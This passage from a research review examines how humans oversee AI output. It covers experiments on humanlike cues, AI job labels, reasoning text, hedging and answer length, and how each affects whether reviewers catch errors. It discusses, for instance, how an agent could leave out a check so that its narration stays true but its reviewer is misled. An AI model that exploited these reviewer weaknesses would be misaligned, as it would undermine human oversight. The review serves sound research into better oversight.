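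Humanlike cues may work differently when an agent also explains itself. In *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, Deng, Li and Zhang (2024) registered a plan to test this with agents that shop on people's behalf. They would randomly assign people to an agent with humanlike cues, explanations, both or neither, then have them play a trust game with it. Li, Deng, Ling and Zhang later published results in *Trust Formation in AI Delegation* (2026). According to the CHI 2026 map's review of that paper, adding humanlike cues to an agent that explained itself reduced trust in an online experiment with 900 people, but in a laboratory experiment with 57 people, participants trusted the agent with both features most.

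The paper attributes the difference to how closely people paid attention, which the laboratory experiment measured with eye tracking. If so, humanlike cues interfere with an explanation when people are skimming but help when they are engaged. That would matter for review, since someone approving their fiftieth request of the day is probably more like a distracted online participant than a laboratory one. But if the 57 people were divided among the four planned groups, each group had only about 14, so a difference between them could easily be chance. The two experiments also differed in their participants and setting. The agents had static avatars and written explanations, so neither experiment tested whether first-person wording such as "I compared three sellers" works differently from "Three sellers compared".

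### Errors caught

In one large experiment, Wiles, of Boston University, and colleagues at the research institute of the consulting firm BCG planted errors in documents for 1,261 human resources and finance managers to find. Each manager got five documents and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible, according to the magazine Success. Everyone got the same documents, but the researchers varied who had supposedly produced them. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, they told one group it was an AI tool, another that it was an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the third that it was a human employee called Alex. Alex and ALEX-3 supposedly reported directly to the manager.

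The label made little difference to most managers. But about 23% worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, and in this group, those who thought the work came from the AI employee caught about 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from the AI tool. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop and doesn't mention that it applies only to this group.

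This experiment is the most relevant of these to reviewers of agents, because the researchers knew where the errors were and changed only the label. But its main result is fragile. About 290 managers worked for organisations that put AI on their organisational chart, fewer than 100 for each label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to these organisations, and the managers there may have had more experience with AI or more confidence in it than others. It's therefore unclear whether putting AI on the chart makes people more sensitive to the label.

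The fall could also mean that managers were worse at telling errors from correct work, were less willing to flag errors, or read fewer documents in the 20 minutes. Distinguishing the first two explanations would require the managers' false alarm rate. The experiment's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists outcomes including error detection, requests for others to review the work and confidence in signing it off, which make the experiment much more informative than a trust rating. But the label combined a name, a job and a place in the hierarchy, while the wording of the documents stayed the same. The result therefore concerns what people think an AI is, and may not apply to how an agent describes its actions.

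The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that managers checked work most carefully when they thought a person had done it. This complicates the idea that people check less when something seems human. Managers know that human employees make mistakes, and they are used to answering for those mistakes. They may give an AI "employee" some of a colleague's independence without checking its work as carefully.

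### Blame, intent and betrayal

The managers who caught fewer errors also shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI. BCG reports that the employee label lowered the accountability managers assigned to individuals by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's share by 8. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an interview in which a manager said that when an agent named Kevin got something wrong, people at the organisation would say "Kevin made a mistake".

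A shift in blame could reduce checking even if reviewers trust the agent no more than before. If the reviewer expects the agent to take the blame, the loss L in the earlier inequality is smaller for the reviewer, although the company loses just as much. In the earlier example, checking a deletion was worth up to three minutes, but for a reviewer who expects to do only half of the repair work, it is worth up to a minute and a half. The managers' experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the label could have affected blame and checking separately.

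People may also shift responsibility to an AI that doesn't seem especially human. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 people could make a real decision about a charitable donation or delegate it. They were more willing to delegate when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person. Delegating made them feel less responsible, especially when the delegate was an AI. If people shifted more responsibility to whatever seemed more human, the effect should have been stronger with the person. But these participants were handing over a decision, whereas a reviewer has explicitly kept one.

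Fear of betrayal might have the opposite effect and make people more cautious. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* proposes that people who see an AI as able to think and plan trust the AI itself, while people who see it as a simple device trust its designer. A failure should feel more like a betrayal to the first group, and people who anticipate that feeling may trust the AI less from the start. A reviewer who once approved a bad deletion because they relied on "David" might then become warier than one who relied on a backup tool. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it concerns trust rather than error detection.

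There is even less evidence about intent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers, asked participants whether an adviser seemed to respond "with its own intention". This question checked whether the humanlike version came across as humanlike and did not concern a mistake. None of these experiments showed people an unauthorised action described in two voices and asked whether the agent had meant to exceed its permission. They therefore did not test the prediction, drawn from Summerfield and colleagues, that narration makes reviewers see bad motives behind vague instructions.

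### Why the results differ

Some of these cues made the systems seem just slightly more human. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, people rated even the adviser with a photograph, a name and a friendly manner only 0.57 points more human than the fully machine-like one on a seven-point scale. Holbrook and colleagues' participants rated the humanoid 2.61 out of 5 for human-likeness and the machine with the text box 2.30. A participant who saw the humanlike version in *More Isn't Always Better* still noticed "an artificial input-output pattern", because the assistant always based its advice on the same three features. An agent that narrates every step of an afternoon's work might seem much more human than any of these systems, or its repeated phrases might make it seem less human.

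The cues also convey different things. A friendly tone suggests good intentions, a coherent answer suggests ability, and a job title suggests that someone else is responsible. Only some of these cues give people a reason to accept a claim about backups. Unlike a photograph, confident wording and first-person hedges give people information about how sure the agent is.

The task also affects what people want from a humanlike system. In three experiments with 624 people, Hüholt found that people wanted more warmth and empathy from a chatbot for humanlike tasks than for computer-like ones. Humanlike tasks also led people to attribute more of a mind to the chatbot but trust it less. Deleting backups is a very computer-like task, so a chatty agent might irritate reviewers there but reassure them when it drafts a letter of condolence. Holbrook and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their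 small effect. They suggest that a humanoid robot has no obvious advantage at classifying images, but that people might trust it much more to judge someone's intentions.

The evidence on topics within a single study is weaker. Kadambi and colleagues report that personal topics such as relationships strengthened the effects of their cues. But topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no two topics differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

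Reactions also depend on people's backgrounds. Some participants enjoyed an AI's dialect that others found a caricature, and giving an AI a job title mainly affected managers whose organisations already treated AI as staff. If reactions vary this much, an average from online volunteers may be a poor guide to how engineers who approve an agent's commands every day would respond.

### What no change in trust leaves open

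An experiment may find no significant change in trust only because it was too small for the cue it used. In Reani and colleagues' data, people who rated the adviser one point more human rated their trust in its competence about 0.21 points higher. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points, so even if the whole correlation were causal, the style would have raised this kind of trust by only about 0.06 points (0.29 × 0.21). With about 628 people in each half of the sample, random differences between the halves would typically be about 0.05 points. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a 0.06-point effect, so its result doesn't refute the idea that seeming human increases trust. It does suggest that this particular style of conversation wouldn't increase trust by much.

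Even a precise finding that trust stayed the same would not show whether reviewers detected errors equally well. The invented reviewers from the earlier example judged 200 actions, of which 20 were wrong. With display A, they rejected 12 wrong actions and 18 sound ones, which gave a d′ of about 1.5. If a more humanlike version of the display led them to reject 10 wrong actions and 20 sound ones, they would still approve 170 actions in total and might report the same trust in the agent. But their d′ would fall to about 1.2, and trust ratings or approval counts alone would not reveal the decline.

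## Experiments that show or hide the AI's reasoning

Reasoning text is supposed to explain a particular action, which a photograph or a job title can't do. In several experiments, people saw an AI's answer or recommendation with or without reasoning text. Removing the text removes both its content and its voice, so these experiments test more than humanlike presentation. They also didn't involve agents. Participants judged job candidates, funding applications, exam answers and trivia.

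### When the reader knows more than the AI

Reviewers often know things that an agent doesn't. For example, an office manager may know that the billing folder is off limits even if nobody told the agent. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use that knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, the participants and the AI both saw scores for education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI couldn't see this score. Participants gave their own verdict on each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation,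 and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but never learned which ones were correct.

One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner labelled "AI is thinking". The second group also read one paragraph of reasoning, and the third read three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
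| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy between the two halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Both kinds of reasoning significantly raised agreement with the AI in the second half and significantly reduced the rise in accuracy, but the effects were small. Out of 20 candidates, extensive reasoning led the average participant to agree with the AI on about 0.9 more, and it reduced the rise in accuracy by about 0.6 correct decisions.

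Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning "crowds out" people's own knowledge, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The figures measure how much accuracy rose from the first half to the second, and the researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was the better judge. That left less room to improve. For example, if reasoning raised first-half accuracy from 65% to 67% and everyone scored 83% in the second half, the rise would shrink from 18 points to 16 even though nobody had neglected the personality scores.

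The agreement figures are harder to dismiss. When the personality scores appeared, agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group without reasoning but by only about 9 points in the two groups that had read reasoning. Those two groups were therefore less inclined to stop agreeing with the AI when they had good reason to. But agreement rates don't show how many of the extra agreements were mistakes, so they can't separate sensitivity from response bias.

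The model's raw reasoning was too long to show in this experiment, so the researchers had a model rewrite it as narrated reasoning, in the first person, as if it were "figuring things out in the moment". One example began, "When I look at our past hiring decisions, I notice a clear case". No group read the same reasons in an impersonal voice, so the experiment can't show whether words like "I" and "our" had any effect. Even the group without reasoning saw a humanlike cue, a spinner with a message that the AI was thinking.

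The rewriting also removed much of the doubt from the reasoning. Under the instructions, the extensive version had to give three reasons supporting the final decision, and the brief version could not reach conclusions like "difficult to decide". Raw reasoning often includes second thoughts that could make a reader more cautious. The results therefore apply better to the tidy summaries in many commercial products than to raw reasoning.

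Three paragraphs of reasoning persuaded people no more than one did. This fits poorly with the idea that length persuades, which Steyvers and colleagues' experiment supported, and better with Langer's finding that people may be satisfied by the mere presence of a reason. The results are also some evidence against Lack and colleagues' view that people defer to an AI when they think it knows more than they do, because the AI's reasoning swayed participants who knew it lacked a score they had. But they may have thought the AI was better at learning from the ten past decisions, and it was better when both had the same information.

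### A recommendation with and without its reasons

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 real funding applications to the 2024 health challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social entrepreneurs. MIT Solve gets more applications than its staff can easily screen. The screeners were 156 students and 72 staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve.

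GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each application on five criteria. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no recommendations, recommendations alone, or recommendations with a rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's, including when they couldn't see its recommendations.

| | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
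|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Applications GPT-4 passed | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Applications GPT-4 failed | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The bare recommendation raised agreement by 19 points, and the rationale added only two more. Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the applicants had at least a prototype, and two were subjective, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. But when GPT-4 failed an application on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw the rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 failed an application on a factual criterion. Experts and students responded in much the same way.

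The verification cost account would predict this pattern. A screener can look in the application for evidence of a prototype, but can't determine from any passage whether the application deserves an outside reviewer's time.

Time pressure may have strengthened the effect. Screeners had a two-and-a-half-minute timer for each application, but most people would need around four minutes to read all five rationales, which totaled about 1,000 words. Anyone who read much of GPT-4's text had less time for the application. Screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override GPT-4's factual objections, especially when they had rationales. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed with GPT-4 and wanted support for their view.

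Lane's team has changed its account of how AI help affects the quality of decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than people without AI help. Rationales made screeners more compliant but no more accurate than bare recommendations did. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a newer version of the research found that bare recommendations improved decisions while recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led screeners to reject more applications that an expert panel would have advanced.

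Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the panel had four experts. A "wrong" decision in this experiment is therefore one that conflicts with their judgment, which is a shaky standard on matters of opinion, where the rationales had most of their effect. The experiment also has the same limitation as Chen and colleagues' because the rationales added arguments as well as a voice. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues report a similar overall pattern in their research on narrative explanations, where people relied more on the AI, even when it was wrong, and were no more accurate.

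The extra errors here were rejections because GPT-4 recommended rejection. An agent that asks permission to delete files is recommending approval, so the same deference would lead people to wrongly approve requests.

### Arguments for and against

According to Okoone, Lane's team proposes testing displays that give reasons both for and against an option. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this kind of two-sided explanation on answers to difficult exam questions.

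The questions came from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants were high school graduates, whom the researchers expected to follow an explanation but not to solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

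- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning text;
- the answer with a summary of that text;
- the answer with an argument for it, which a different model wrote afterwards;
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards by that other model.

Their main measure, false trust, is the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. It can be written as

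false trust = wM / [wM + (1 − w)A]

where w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, M is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and A is the share of right answers that they accept. In this experiment w was 0.5. People who saw the full reasoning text accepted 54% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones, so their false trust was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.75), or 41.9%.

In the table below, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas given earlier, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit. Palod and colleagues reported the other figures.

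| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

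The paper's tables are slightly inconsistent. Its overall accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 55% of wrong answers with the full text, 47% with the two-sided explanation and 53% with the answer alone. Using those figures would not change the comparison.

In the figures Palod and colleagues report, false trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone, yet they state that reasoning text and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" by comparison. They acknowledge the higher false trust for the answer alone in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. They report no significance test for their claim. One-sided arguments raised the share of wrong answers accepted by about four points, but the full reasoning text left it almost unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't support the prediction, drawn earlier from Kambhampati's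 position paper, that people would accept fewer errors if they couldn't see the reasoning.

People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with the two-sided explanation (d′ = 0.54) and the full reasoning text (d′ = 0.57), and their accuracy was identical, although the paper also concludes that only the two-sided explanation "genuinely improves" this ability. The two displays differed mainly in response bias, as people who saw the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The d′ formula predicts that if readers of the full reasoning text had rejected as many right answers as the two-sided group did, they would have accepted about 45% of wrong answers, slightly fewer than the two-sided group's 46.9%. These figures suggest that telling people to be stricter could have had the same effect as showing them the arguments against an answer.

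Even that comparison is uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, and chance would typically produce a gap of about seven points between two groups of that size. The gap in wrong answers accepted between the full reasoning text and the two-sided explanation was also seven points. For d′, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.26 between two values, so even the largest gap in the table, between 0.16 and 0.57, could be due to chance. These estimates treat every judgment as independent, but each person made eight, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The experiment can't establish whether any of the explanations helped.

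False trust is still useful to a company that wants to know how many of the actions its reviewers approved were bad, but it depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been 3.7% with the full reasoning text and 3.5% with the two-sided explanation. A reviewer can also have low false trust by approving very little. A comparison of displays therefore needs to use the same AI error rate for each and report the share of sound actions that reviewers rejected.

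#### What the arguments against contain

For the two-sided explanations, the model had to write reasons why the answer might be wrong even when it was right. In the example that Palod and colleagues publish, the answer was right, so the argument against it could only list mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong in one of the steps. A reader who can't do the calculation cannot tell such an invented objection from a real one.

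The two-sided explanation may have misled some people who would otherwise have judged the AI correctly. When participants said they knew the answer, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. When they thought they could solve the problem given more time, they were correct 47.4% of the time with the answer alone and 64.0% with the explanation. These figures come from even fewer judgments than the overall ones, so they are only suggestive.

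One objection to the proposed deletion of backups might be that three of the 14 files have no newer copy, which a reviewer could check and act on. Another might be that someone could need the files one day, but that is true of almost any file. If a display always includes an objection that general, reviewers may just learn to ignore objections.

#### First-person text and its impersonal summary

Two of the displays Palod and colleagues tested differ in voice, although the study was not designed to test its effect. In their published example, R1's full reasoning text begins "We are asked" and is interrupted by "But wait", while the summary describes the same solution mostly in textbook style. People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when shown the full text than when shown the summary, as would be expected if a humanlike voice made them more willing to approve. However, the full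 text was also much longer and contained steps and checks that the summary left out, and the differences in acceptance are small enough to be due to chance.

After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning text, the lowest rate, and 83.0% of the time for the one-sided argument. But a different model had written that argument without seeing R1's reasoning, so it couldn't have shown how R1 reached the answer. Participants' sense of understanding therefore didn't indicate whether the text was faithful to R1's reasoning.

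People nevertheless accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full reasoning text helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The paper's other figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful text were wrong, compared with about 56% of those with unhelpful text. Unhelpful text was therefore at best a weak sign of an error, and people gave it too much weight.

#### A number instead of an argument

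A display could also replace the explanation with the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only such an estimate. The researchers called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In an August 2026 revision with a more cautious title, they reported that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). They concluded that no single kind of help works best for every task.

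### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments to measure separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. It also tested whether links to sources helped. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Every participant saw each of these four kinds twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

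The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's. As before, d′ and c follow from these rates.

| Display | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

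The negative values of d′ mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The values are useful for comparing the displays, but they don't show how people would do on ordinary questions.

Explanations mainly changed response bias. They made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, and the small rise in d′ could easily be due to chance. Sources raised d′ by about 0.49, roughly three times the difference chance would typically produce. They made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which a change in response bias alone can't explain.

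Theta's explanations raised agreement even though they gave population figures and similar details without "I" or any account of deliberation. A company that removed the first person from its agent's explanations might therefore keep much of their persuasive effect. Kim and colleagues did not test a first-person version, which might have been even more persuasive.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. The links were real, relevant and generally accurate. Invented or irrelevant ones might have made wrong answers seem more credible without giving people a way to spot the errors.

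Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent with it. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and these occurred in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

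Sources also seemed to protect people less from Theta's errors when they came with an explanation. When Theta was wrong, people agreed with it 68.2% of the time if they saw only sources and 76.9% of the time if they also saw an explanation. They opened the sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

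## What readers catch and what they misread in written reasoning

Theta's explanations contradicted its answers by accident, and nobody asked participants to look for contradictions. Other researchers have deliberately put errors into reasoning text and asked people to find them, which is a better test of what readers notice. But someone could find every error and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer, because the text may not reflect that process.

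### Missing steps

In the largest of these experiments, from *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each judged a single piece of reasoning. They saw an image and a short description of a social situation, then an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V had written the reasoning, and the researchers checked it for errors before planting one of three kinds:

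- an omission, made by deleting a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothing over the gap;
- a contradiction, made by rewriting a sentence so that it denied its original claim and clashed with the rest;
- an invention, made by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description.

Other texts were left without errors. Half of the verdicts matched the labels in the researchers' scenario source. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. For texts without errors, they said yes 15.5% of the time. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the overall rates, using that 15.5% as the false alarm rate.

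| Text | Flagged as containing an error | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it didn't | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 1.51 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 1.44 |

People were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other errors. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing the text with the picture. To notice an omission, they have to know what should be there. The wording of the question may also have lowered the rate for omissions, because a missing step isn't obviously "a factual or logical error". The researchers add that some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

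Omissions matter with agents because an agent can leave out a step without writing anything false. Suppose the agent that proposes to delete the backups compared the dates of the files but never compared the folder with the manager's instruction. "I checked for newer copies" would be true, and nothing on the screen would show that the other check was missing. A reviewer who noticed the gap would still have to look elsewhere to learn whether the agent had skipped the check or just not mentioned it. Omissions may also be common. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in explanations from six models, it found more omissions than contradictions or inventions.

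A second model won't necessarily catch what a person misses. When the six models were asked the same question as the participants, they caught 30–68% of omissions, compared with 70–94% of contradictions. The wording of the question made a large difference. In a separate check of three prompts, the model acting as judge caught 31% of omissions with the general question and 79% once the prompt defined the three kinds of error. False alarms stayed at 20% of clean texts, so sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. A third prompt, which told the judge to look for missing premises, raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%, so d′ fell to about 1.3. The participants in this experiment weren't given the definitions, but it would be easy to try this with reviewers.

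People also flagged fewer texts of every kind when the verdict matched the label, though they were no worse at telling omissions from clean texts (a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 0.6 when the verdict didn't match). They seem to have needed a stronger reason to flag a text when they accepted its conclusion. Some of the 27% who flagged a clean text with a mismatched verdict may not have been wrong, because a bad conclusion is decent evidence of a flaw in the reasoning before it. A reviewer who thinks a deletion looks right may similarly accept a poor justification for it. That does no harm if the deletion is fine, but the agent may give the same justification for a later one that isn't.

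### Confidence and doubt

The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in others. People flagged 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their stated trust differed little, averaging 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively on a seven-point scale.

In the paper's statistical model, confident wording multiplied the odds that someone would flag an error by about 0.61 compared with neutral wording (the coefficient is −0.49, and e^−0.49 ≈ 0.61). A person with an even chance of flagging an error in a neutral text would have a 38% chance of flagging it in a confident one. The raw percentages, which don't adjust for the scenario or the type of error, give a milder ratio of about 0.77.

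*Critical or Compliant?* concludes that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But its percentages for tone seem to include the clean texts, because they average about 46%, while people flagged about 58% of the flawed texts. So confident wording may have made people less willing to flag any text, flawed or not, which would be a change in response bias.

None of this research tested the first person. An older paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), suggests that how sure an answer sounds matters far more than whether it contains "I". People relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question 4% of the time when it began with either "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", and 92% of the time when it began with either "I'm completely sure it's" or "With high certainty it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for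 each phrase, so a modest effect of the pronoun might not show up in these figures.

Confident phrases do harm only when the answer is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) therefore measures the risk by multiplying how often people rely on such phrases by how often the model is overconfident. By this measure, the risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

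#### When "I'm not sure" helps

Before the Theta experiment, some of the same researchers had tested whether humanlike expressions of doubt help people judge an AI's answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. One group had no AI. The other three saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, like "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, like "It's not clear, but it seems".

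People whose AI never hedged answered 63.9% of questions correctly. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%, a significant improvement, while impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of hedge wasn't significant either, so the result doesn't show that the pronoun made the difference. People also rated the AI no more humanlike when it used first-person hedges, and they said they were less willing to use it than people who saw impersonal ones. The group without any AI did best, at 74.2%, which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

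The hedges helped people judge even the answers that had none. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether that particular answer was wrong. The first-person group was about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones whether the answer had a hedge (d′ of about 1.29) or not (1.26), while d′ was only about 0.76 in the group that saw no hedges. Perhaps an occasional "I'm not sure" reminded people that the AI was fallible and made them check all of its answers. The first-person group reported searching the internet for more questions than the group without hedges (27.0% compared with 19.1%), but the difference was not significant. The experiment lasted about 20 minutes, and the effect of such a reminder could wear off over weeks of use.

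A more recent experiment is closer to an agent's work. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it on a board the person can't see. The 210 participants read these exchanges and said how they would respond to each placement. Those who read the AI's ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their ratings didn't separate wrong placements from right ones at all. Another group read messages that also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about some of the wrong placements. This group accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones, a d′ of about 1.0.

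However, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and added doubt only to those, so a hedge always signaled an error. They also tried basing hedges on the AI's estimate of its uncertainty, as a real product would have to. Participants deferred to these hedges but didn't make better decisions. On the turns used in this experiment, the AI's estimate was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones.

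Lookalikes seem to be part of the problem. When the researchers put similar pieces among the options, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the AI's stated uncertainty barely changed. It tended to choose a wrong lookalike about as confidently as it would have chosen the right piece. An agent choosing between the folders "billing" and "billing-old" could make the same kind of mistake, and the reviewer would see no hint of doubt in its narration.

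Displaying uncertainty as numbers or colours doesn't clearly solve this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. Colouring individual words by the model's uncertainty made people agree with the model more. Showing a score for each step of the reasoning led them to check less themselves, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

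### Length and layout

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. It is less clear whether length also affects how many errors they catch. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 answers that GPT-5 wrote to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers contradicted themselves by following sound reasoning with a wrong conclusion.

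| Length of answer | Wrong answers recognised (95% interval) | Right answers recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% | 0.3 |

The paper suggests that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot". But each answer came in only one length, so there were only two or three wrong answers at each length, seven in all. A single obvious error in a medium-length answer could have produced the whole peak. Even the "long" answers had at most 150 words, much less than an agent may write in an afternoon. Some participants noticed the contradictions, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end", but many still followed the conclusion.

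Dense material may make errors as hard to catch as long text does. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and form and missed well-written errors, although the evaluation forms also changed between rounds.

Breaking reasoning into labelled parts might help readers find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats for GPT-5's reasoning on 50 participants. Some texts contained one planted error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, and participants had to pick the step where it occurred. The table shows three of the formats.

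| Format | Planted errors located | Clean texts wrongly flagged | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Readers did best with plain steps, but slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. The format with smaller problems got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, but it also produced the most false alarms. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are shaky because they could come from only two false alarms in 26 clean texts and five in 24. The gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors is too large to dismiss as an effect of small numbers, but the formats also differed in wording and length, which may have made errors easier to see in some of them.

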